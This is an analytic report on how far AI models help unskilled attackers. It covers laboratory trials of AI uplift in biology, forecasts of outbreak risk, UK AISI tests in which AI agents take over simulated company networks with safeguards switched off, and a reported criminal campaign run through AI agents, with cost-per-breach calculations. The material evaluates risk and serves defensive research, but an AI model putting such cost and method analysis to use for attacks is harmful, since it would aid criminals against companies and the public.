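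If that is right, safe territory matters as much as technology. Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda is regaining it. He cites a UN report of up to eight new training camps in Afghanistan in 2024, and a US intelligence chief who admitted that America can collect less information there than when it had troops in the country. This weakens Shapiro's reassurance about 11 September, which assumed that such bases no longer existed. Safe territory would also give an organised group more time to benefit from AI.

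### Whether the old limits still apply

Everyone in this debate can cite the same history. Those who are more worried point out that past groups failed because they lacked things that AI may now supply. Harmouch argues that a lack of expertise was once a hard limit, but that technology, including AI, now allows determined groups to get past it. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Harmouch quotes, once warned that terrorists had mostly been "technically challenged" and that the situation could change overnight if they no longer were.

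A more specific worry comes from the history of secret programmes, whose leaders appointed loyal but incompetent people because competent people might not be loyal. With a good enough AI system, a group could keep a loyal but unqualified person in charge and get the expertise from the system.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is sceptical of this because, she argues, a tool does nothing without a user, and new tools tend to create problems that only an experienced user can recognise. When her interviewer suggested an automated assistant that could visually assess whether a beginner's cells were healthy, she doubted that a machine could capture that kind of tacit knowledge. That doubt now looks weaker than the rest of her argument, since CSIS reports that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The person using the equipment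 still has to be able to carry out the advice.

CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, not to produce a wave of sophisticated attacks. Many plots fail because the people involved panic, make basic mistakes or cannot organise themselves, and a chatbot can give only limited help with these problems. CSIS also expects AI to help the authorities find suspicious purchases and connect scattered records, though this could lead to more false accusations. A group that uses a company's chatbot instead of recruiting an expert avoids the risk that the expert might talk, but the company may keep logs of the group's questions.

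The disagreement matters most for a group like Aum, which already had the motive and the money, and which police were slow to investigate. An AI system might have made up for some of the group's missing experience and helped its scientists see that their work was failing, but Asahara would still have decided whether to act on that information.

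## What trials show about AI help in biology

Experiments can partly answer whether an AI system could have made up for the experience that Aum's scientists lacked. The obvious method is to put beginners in a laboratory and give some of them AI. This is slow and expensive, so most researchers have instead asked people to answer questions or write plans. The largest laboratory trial found no clear effect of AI on whether beginners finished the work, but a study of computer-based tasks found that AI made beginners four times as accurate.

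### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Righetti, who built the model of lone attackers described earlier, was a senior author of the paper. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

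All participants took a four-hour course on using AI. A random draw then assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions and had to work out for themselves how to do each task. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

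The five tasks used low-risk materials to simulate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
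|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so by the usual standard they could be due to luck. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of AI users succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63 per cent of the others, and this difference was significant. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner.

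Hong and colleagues divided the main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. AI therefore seems to have helped people start tasks and get further with them, though it did not clearly help more people finish.

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy sample looks like, which is hard to describe in words. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

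### Why nine completions settle so little

Suppose two friends test a new fishing bait. One catches five fish with the old bait and the other catches four with the new one. They have learned almost nothing about the bait, but would have learned a good deal from catches of 500 and 400.

The trial had the same problem. If two more AI users had completed the core tasks, the AI group would have been ahead. The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

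A study's *power* is the chance that it will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and with 75 people in each group the trial would have had 90 per cent power to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten completions in the AI group instead of five.

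Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated chance that AI helped at all was about 85 per cent. They turned to this analysis because few people completed the tasks, and it deserves less weight than the one they had planned. Its most useful result is the upper limit, which suggests that the AI of mid-2025 did not triple a beginner's chances.

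If AI raised the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of three independent tasks, it would raise the chance of completing all three 2.7-fold. The model's estimate for the whole sequence was only 1.3-fold. One reason is that the tasks were far from independent. If they had been, the success rates in the table imply that only two to four of the 153 participants would have completed all three core tasks, but nine did. A few participants were good at all the tasks, and most of them would probably have finished even without AI.

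This matters for estimating risk, because a real attacker who got that far would probably also be unusually able. A tool can help the average beginner a good deal without making many more people capable of the whole project. The five people who finished with only the internet show that the baseline was not zero. This does not contradict Righetti's estimate that only about 1 per cent of science graduates could do the laboratory work for an attack, because the organisers had supplied the equipment and simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one working project.

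### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The results for individual tasks do not fit so well with the view that tacit knowledge is the bottleneck, which older research on weapons programmes suggests and the trial as a whole seems at first to support. Cell culture depends heavily on practised manual skill and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI helped most clearly there. The DNA task involved more computer work, and the AI group did slightly worse on it.

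In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's chat logs and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Their analysis, for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, focused on decisions in the DNA task that participants could make at a computer before starting any practical work.

In the AI group, 29 people made their last attempt with choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) completed the task. The success rate based on the original records was about half that. According to those records, 60 people got as far as asking for materials and 56 of them asked for the right ones, so 12 successes came to 21 per cent. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and some then used the wrong ones.

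The models had often given bad advice, and newer models can improve on that advice more easily than they can teach manual skills. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32 per cent of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because someone who can spot bad advice is likely to be better at the practical work too.

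Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift, but this was still a prediction in November 2026.

A much smaller trial had given a more favourable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to attempt a common three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five using only the internet.

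Even if AI made no difference, the AI group would lead by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four of five with AI and two or three of five without it (the paper is inconsistent). Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so those totals are a poor guide to what beginners can do alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should aim to describe how people use AI rather than to reach statistical significance. For example, while designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. An experienced technician would have ignored this, but a beginner may spend time looking for the button.

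### Questions and plans

The study with the fourfold result, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), was done entirely on computers. The company Scale AI and SecureBio gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems related to biosecurity. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with AI for some questions and without it for others. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer coding problems, usually one each.

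People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes that result less impressive.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier hides how low the scores were, about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. But if novices could not solve some of the problems at all without AI, getting one in six of those right would be a real change.

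AI alone often did better than beginners with AI, so some of the beginners must have asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers. The same problem may have affected the laboratory trial, where people who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40 per cent of AI users never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A beginner may not know which details matter, and so may leave out the one that would have let the model identify the mistake.

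Planning trials require participants to do more than give a correct answer. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people drew up plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies were very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

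A plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not 2.53 times as likely to work. One plan can score higher than another because it gets more steps right, and both can still contain errors that make them fail. Anthropic reported that in a similar trial with an earlier model, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The largest planning study found that AI helped much less. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon. The 527 participants had a little relevant education but no expertise, and 139 of them worked on biological scenarios. Some planned with the model, some planned without it, and some planned without it and then used it to revise their work. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

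Gupta and colleagues set a demanding test for what they called material uplift. On at least one measure, AI had to improve both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount that was at least a tenth of the marking scale. The biological plans did not pass, although experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19 per cent of cases. Of the four kinds of weapon in the study, only radiological weapons passed, and Amazon retrained the model until they no longer did. Gupta and colleagues also cite a RAND exercise with 2023 models, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks and AI made no significant difference.

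These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the studies used different models, tasks and marking schemes. But they make it unwise to treat 2.53 as a general measure of how much AI helps people plan.

### How the same AI can help by such different amounts

Four studies of beginners compared people using AI with people using the internet alone.

| Study | What people had to do | Participants | Result with AI, compared with internet alone |
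|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve problems on a computer | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | Write a plan | 139 in biology | No material uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | Do laboratory work for eight weeks | 153 | 4 completions against 5; about 1.4-fold for a typical task |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Do laboratory work for three days | 10 | 3 first-time successes against 1 |

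Multiple-choice tests and laboratory work differ mainly in how much a person still has to do after the AI answers. On a test, someone who trusts the right answer only has to tick the box. In the laboratory, they have to carry out the advice, notice when something looks wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice about it. They can fail at any of these steps, so the AI's initial advantage shrinks along the way.

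Written tests also make AI help look more useful because they give partial credit. Someone who gets four-fifths of the way through a problem instead of one-fifth scores four times as high, but in the laboratory they would still have no finished product. Measuring progress through the 22 steps of the laboratory trial in effect gave partial credit too, and it showed a more consistent benefit than the completion rate did.

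Repeated attempts may have reduced the gap further. Participants in the laboratory could try each task as often as they liked, so someone without AI could fail on Monday, watch another video and succeed on Thursday. Someone answering a quiz question has no failed experiment to show them their mistake. When people can retry, AI may mainly save them time, which would matter more in a trial with a tighter deadline.

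The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that how much AI helps probably depends on what the user already knows. Someone with experience in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill a gap in their knowledge while relying on their own practical skill. AI may help this kind of user most, and their position is almost the opposite of the beginner's in the laboratory trial.

### What forecasters expected

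Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many beginners would complete the core tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet alone | AI and internet |
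|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the least accurate, mainly because they expected too much of beginners. The former Soviet scientist who told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that making a weapon would be easy made a similar mistake. But the virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would make people only 1.3 times as likely to finish, which is close to the later estimate for the core tasks. There were only 17 virologists, so a few unusual answers could have shifted the median.

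The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent.

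Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent of the AI group finished and only 5 per cent of the internet group did. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold difference in completion rates only about doubled the estimated risk.

A simple calculation gives much the same answer. If beginners accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3 per cent, and everything else, such as accidents at professional laboratories, accounted for 0.2, then multiplying the beginners' share by five gives a total of 0.7 per cent. Multiplying it by ten gives 1.2 per cent, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3 per cent for a trial with a 50 per cent success rate. Nobody asked the forecasters to reason this way, and medians from a varied group need not add up. Still, the figures suggest that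 they thought most of the existing risk had little to do with what beginners can learn from a chatbot.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7 per cent of AI users to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. In a group of 77, 7 per cent is about five people, one more than finished in 2025. If bad advice mattered as much as the reanalysis suggests, that forecast looks too low.

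### What the trials leave out

The participants were mostly students earning an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but they could not study the tasks at home, and they all stopped after eight weeks. A committed attacker could spend a year on the project and study at any hour. But the attacker would also have to find a place to work and obtain everything without attracting attention, whereas Active Site gave its participants a stocked laboratory. The trial could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker would achieve.

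Both laboratory trials tested only beginners. The lack of experts is the more serious omission, because biologists with doctorates account for most of today's expected attempts in Righetti's model. Anthropic found that AI also raised the scores of biologists with doctorates on written tasks, but this does not show how much it would help them in practice. Trials with expert teams are difficult, according to an essay published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research would need closer supervision.

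Trials are also slow. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The essay by one of the people who worked on it says that four new leading models came out while it was running, and recommends running such trials about twice a year, with cheaper tests in between.

In the meantime, AI companies have had to assess newer models themselves. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusions.

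OpenAI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra working alone rather than helping a human beginner. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which the model had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work with harmless organisms. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be worrying. In a separate test, two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at devising new biological threats.

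A simulation leaves out the physical details that make laboratory work hard for beginners. It may be a better guide to what AI could do with an automated laboratory, where the user's skill would matter much less.

The trial's results are harder to apply to the public because its participants used models without safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public version with biology safeguards and a less restricted one for approved organisations. A beginner using the public version might get less help than the trial's participants did, even from a much better model. But safeguards are not always an obstacle, since about 90 per cent of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting the sensitive information they needed.

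The internet-only group will also be harder to recreate. Active Site had to block AI on participants' devices and on the network, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported using it occasionally. Now that ordinary search engines answer questions with AI, a person who uses the internet without it is no longer a typical beginner. Researchers could give the comparison group last year's free AI instead, but that stricter baseline would hide any gains that built up over several models.

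## What an AI-assisted cyberattack now costs

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can attempt one from beginning to end, and researchers can calculate the cost of the AI from its developer's prices. Testing whether AI helps beginners in biology requires a laboratory and weeks of waiting. In the best-documented cyberattack cases from late 2026, the AI typically cost between about $50 and $430 per success. These figures exclude an attacker's other expenses, and some come from tests that were easier than a real attack.

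### Simulated company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and asks AI models to take them over without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first success by an AI model, in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

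AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from a few weeks later. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A gap of three successes in ten attempts could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

AISI gave the models access to these networks at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. These conditions made the attacks easier, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

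If an attempt cost the same with either version of Mythos Preview, the rise from 3 successes in 10 to 6 would halve the average cost per success. Models were also completing longer tasks within a fixed token limit. AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for, and measures how long a task it can complete 80 per cent of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more.

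### The price of the hardest network

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no weak route deliberately built in for models to find, and experts had reviewed its security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced in December that two OpenAI models had beaten it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

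| Model | Complete takeovers | Median time | Median AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but it could still fail sometimes, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

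Both successful models cost roughly $10 an hour, well below the British minimum wage. GPT-6.2 Astra cost less in total because it finished sooner. Since both models had the same task on the same network, the fall from $429 to $168 is a small part of the data series that Robin Hanson asked for, but it has only two points, both from one company's models.

The nearest human benchmark is the 20 hours for The Last Ones. Those 20 hours would cost about $5,000 at the $500,000 salary that Google DeepMind's researchers used in their estimates, or $1,000 at $50 an hour. That is 30 times or six times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, so a person would probably spend longer on it and the saving is probably larger.

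Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching it. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in. The $168 is therefore closer to the price of taking over a network from inside than to that of a whole attack.

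Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

The missing security team may matter most. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by Irregular, the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent on avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target. If defenders detected and stopped nine attacks in ten, and the attacker could simply try again, each success would cost ten times as much, or $1,680, which many people could still afford. But a company that has just stopped an attack will usually be harder to attack again, so this estimate is probably too low.

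Safeguards make attacks more expensive for people who have to use the public version of a model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can use a different model, and in 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability.

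### One operator and 1,200 websites

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) gives the most detailed price for a real campaign. In October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen AI systems that criminals were using and had accidentally exposed on the internet, so Fagerland could watch the attacks as they happened.

The most prolific of these criminals, a Chinese-speaking hacker, left almost all of the work to AI agents. From 25 September, the agents attacked online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, following instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. Fagerland estimated that the AI had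 cost about $5,000, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The hacker seemed to be using both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code.

These figures give a rough price and success rate:

$5,000 ÷ 100 companies = $50 per breach

100 ÷ 1,200 sites = about 8 per cent

Each attempt cost about $4, so the $50 per success includes the cost of 11 failed attempts. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of work for one person at 40 hours a week. The agents finished in three weeks because several could work at once.

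What counted as a breach varied widely. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information, and Deere had no indication that anyone had seen sensitive information. Cummins was investigating a site run by one of its suppliers. Two smaller businesses confirmed that they had been hacked, but the other victims did not reply, so the count of more than 100 victims is based mostly on records of what the agents did. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

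This was also the busiest of about two dozen operations. A less successful operator, who spent the same $4 per attempt but succeeded 2 per cent of the time, would pay about $200 per breach. Fagerland could see only criminals who had exposed their own systems, and more careful ones might have done better or worse.

It is hard to tell how much of the result was uplift, because nobody ran an ordinary automated attack on the same 1,200 sites for comparison. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, thought some of the agents' work was beyond an amateur using other people's tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was less impressed by the AI-run attacks it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and used tools that typical attackers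 already had. But the NCSC credited AI with making attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run at scale. Those gains in speed and scale are still uplift, because a person who could break into any one of 100 sites may not have a year to spend on all of them.

### What the $50 leaves out

The hacker also had to set up the system, turn access into money and risk arrest. Nobody outside the operation knows what these cost, but an example shows how much they could matter. Suppose the hacker's time is worth $50 an hour, setup takes 40 hours, and finding and selling something valuable from each breach takes three hours. Suppose also that the campaign carries a 1 per cent chance of an arrest the hacker would pay $500,000 to avoid.

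| Part of the cost | Per breach, with 100 breaches |
|---|---|
| AI | $50 |
| Setup | $20 |
| Turning access into money | $150 |
| Risk of arrest | $50 |
| Total | $270 |

In this example, AI makes up less than a fifth of the cost, so even free AI would reduce the total only to $220. If only one breach in ten made money, the attacker would spend $2,700 for each paying victim.

The $2,000 setup cost comes to $20 per breach over 100 breaches, but someone who wants to break into a single company has to pay all of it. Cheap AI therefore helps people who attack many targets more than it helps someone with a grudge against one former employer. The person with the grudge also can't move on to another target when the first attempt fails.

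*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. The AI cost less than £150 to find one route that an attacker could have used, and less than £1,000 for the whole project. People spent more time sorting through the AI's reports than on any other part of the work.

The $50 figure may also overstate the cost for some attackers. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that they steal access to paid AI services, so someone else pays. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available attack software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold AI access.

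The risk of arrest is the hardest part to estimate. It can range from almost none in a country that ignores attacks on foreigners to considerable in one that cooperates with the victims' police. The NCSC says that AI-run attacks are currently easy to detect, but defenders can block an attack without knowing who launched it. If easier detection stops attacks without leading to arrests, it mainly lowers their chance of success.

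### Who is worth attacking

Many people have bad passwords and out-of-date software, yet most of them lose no money to hackers in a given year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, offered an economic explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Some attacks, such as sending one email to a million addresses, cost almost the same however many people they reach, while others take effort for each victim. An attacker who has to spend a day on each victim cannot make a living from people with average savings, so they choose the few who are worth much more and ignore nearly everyone else, even people with terrible security.

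A second-hand bookseller has a similar problem. If looking up a book's value takes ten minutes, the bookseller will check only the books that look valuable and may leave a £40 paperback in the 50p box. With a phone app that takes two seconds, the whole box is worth checking.

The 2016 breach of Uber shows why attackers chose large victims. Two hackers found a key to the company's stored data that an engineer had left in its code. They took the details of 57 million riders and drivers, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet. They also tried to get money out of LinkedIn, another large company, which did not pay. For two people, $100,000 is a good return on a few weeks' work. A local taxi firm could have made the same mistake, but if it could afford to pay only $500, the hackers would have done better to look for another large company.

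AI changes this calculation because it can do the searching. According to the NCSC, a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. If finding it costs a few dollars, the local taxi firm's $500 may be worth pursuing.

By the earlier rule, and leaving other costs aside, an actor attempts an attack only if the target is worth more than the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose a person needs 20 hours per attempt at $50 an hour and succeeds as often as the agents in the Reuters case did, one time in 12. Each attempt costs $1,000, so the target has to be worth more than $12,000. With AI, an attempt costs about $4, so the target has to be worth only about $50.

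The other costs in the table add $220 to both figures, which makes the thresholds $12,220 and $270. If the number of targets worth more than a given amount follows a power law with an exponent of 1, like the attackers' budgets in the earlier example, about 45 times as many targets become worth attacking. Without the other costs, the increase would be 240 times. The work that still requires a person therefore protects small victims considerably, and they would lose much of that protection if AI could sell stolen data or negotiate a ransom.

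Herley's later paper, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), applies similar reasoning to fraud. Most people laugh at an email from a stranger who wants help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, and Herley argued that this helps the scammer. Sending emails costs nearly nothing, but a scammer may spend weeks exchanging messages with each person who replies. An absurd story puts off people who would eventually have become suspicious, so the scammer spends those weeks on the people most likely to pay.

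AI gives scammers less reason to filter people out. In *Tailored Truths*, an AI conversation cost half a cent or less. At that price, a scammer can use a believable story and talk to everyone who replies, even if nearly all of them back out. People who were safe because they ignored absurd emails may now get messages that they answer.

Small victims were never completely safe, because attacks that cost the same at any scale have always reached them. In the Reuters case, an attacker tried 1,200 sites, when a person working alone could have tried only a few. The victims included some very large companies, so the case doesn't show that attackers have moved to smaller targets. AI-run attacks are noisy, but that may not help small businesses much, because they are less likely to have anyone watching for intruders.

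### Whether total losses have risen

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in September 2026, covers how attackers misuse AI. According to Mitchell, Google found that spies, criminals and propagandists were moving from making simple requests of AI to using more independent agents in live operations, which leaves defenders less time to respond. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that both criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks.

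Anthropic published similar findings the same week. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) mentions both a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools to exploit software flaws. In September, the security company Gambit described AI-run attacks on 25 companies in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records, according to Claims Journal.

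This is good evidence that real attackers use AI agents and that some of them succeed. AI companies can see how people use their own models, which most outsiders can't. But they can describe only the misuse they notice, and a list of striking cases doesn't show how many attacks failed or how many would have happened anyway. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) takes its title from a remark by Google's researchers. All threat actors presumably use search engines too, so even if the assumption is true, we can infer little about harm from it.

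Evidence on the number of attacks changed during the autumn. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

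The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise without the total number of attacks rising, if existing attackers use AI for attacks they would have made anyway. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Some of the AI-assisted attacks it now sees may be substitutes for older methods. But an attacker who can try 1,200 sites in three weeks has little reason to stop at the number they used to manage, so substitution probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

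Losses would be a better measure of harm than the number of attacks, but the data on them are poor. Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) explains why. Most respondents report no losses and a few report large ones, so a national estimate can depend on one or two answers. If one person in a survey of 1,000, representing a population of 200 million, claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion to the national estimate, even if the person misremembered or made it up.

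It is also unclear what to count. Uber paid $100,000 to the hackers who attacked it, and later paid $148 million to settle with US states over the breach and its failure to report it. Neither figure includes the time that the 57 million people affected may have spent worrying about their details or changing their passwords.

Even a large increase in damage due to AI might not be detectable in estimates of the total. Suppose that criminals repeated the Reuters hacker's success a thousand times in a year, making 100,000 breaches. At $50 per breach, the AI would cost them $5 million. If each breach cost its victim $100,000, the damage would total $10 billion. That is 2 per cent of the $500 billion estimate that Anterola and colleagues used, and far less than the uncertainty in it.

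## How quickly capabilities reach actors with fewer resources

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardest test network for $168, but AISI had switched off the safeguards that come with the public version. A criminal who wants the same ability has to get past those safeguards, train a comparable model, or wait until somebody releases one without them. Very few criminals could afford to train such a model, so how soon criminals get this ability depends heavily on when somebody releases one without safeguards.

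### Two effects of falling cost

As the cost of AI falls, more actors can reach a given level of capability, and an actor with a fixed budget can reach a higher level. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes these as the *access effect* and the *performance effect*. Similarly, a shopper with £300 can buy a television that would have cost £3,000 some years ago, and a shopper with £3,000 can buy a better one than anybody sold then.

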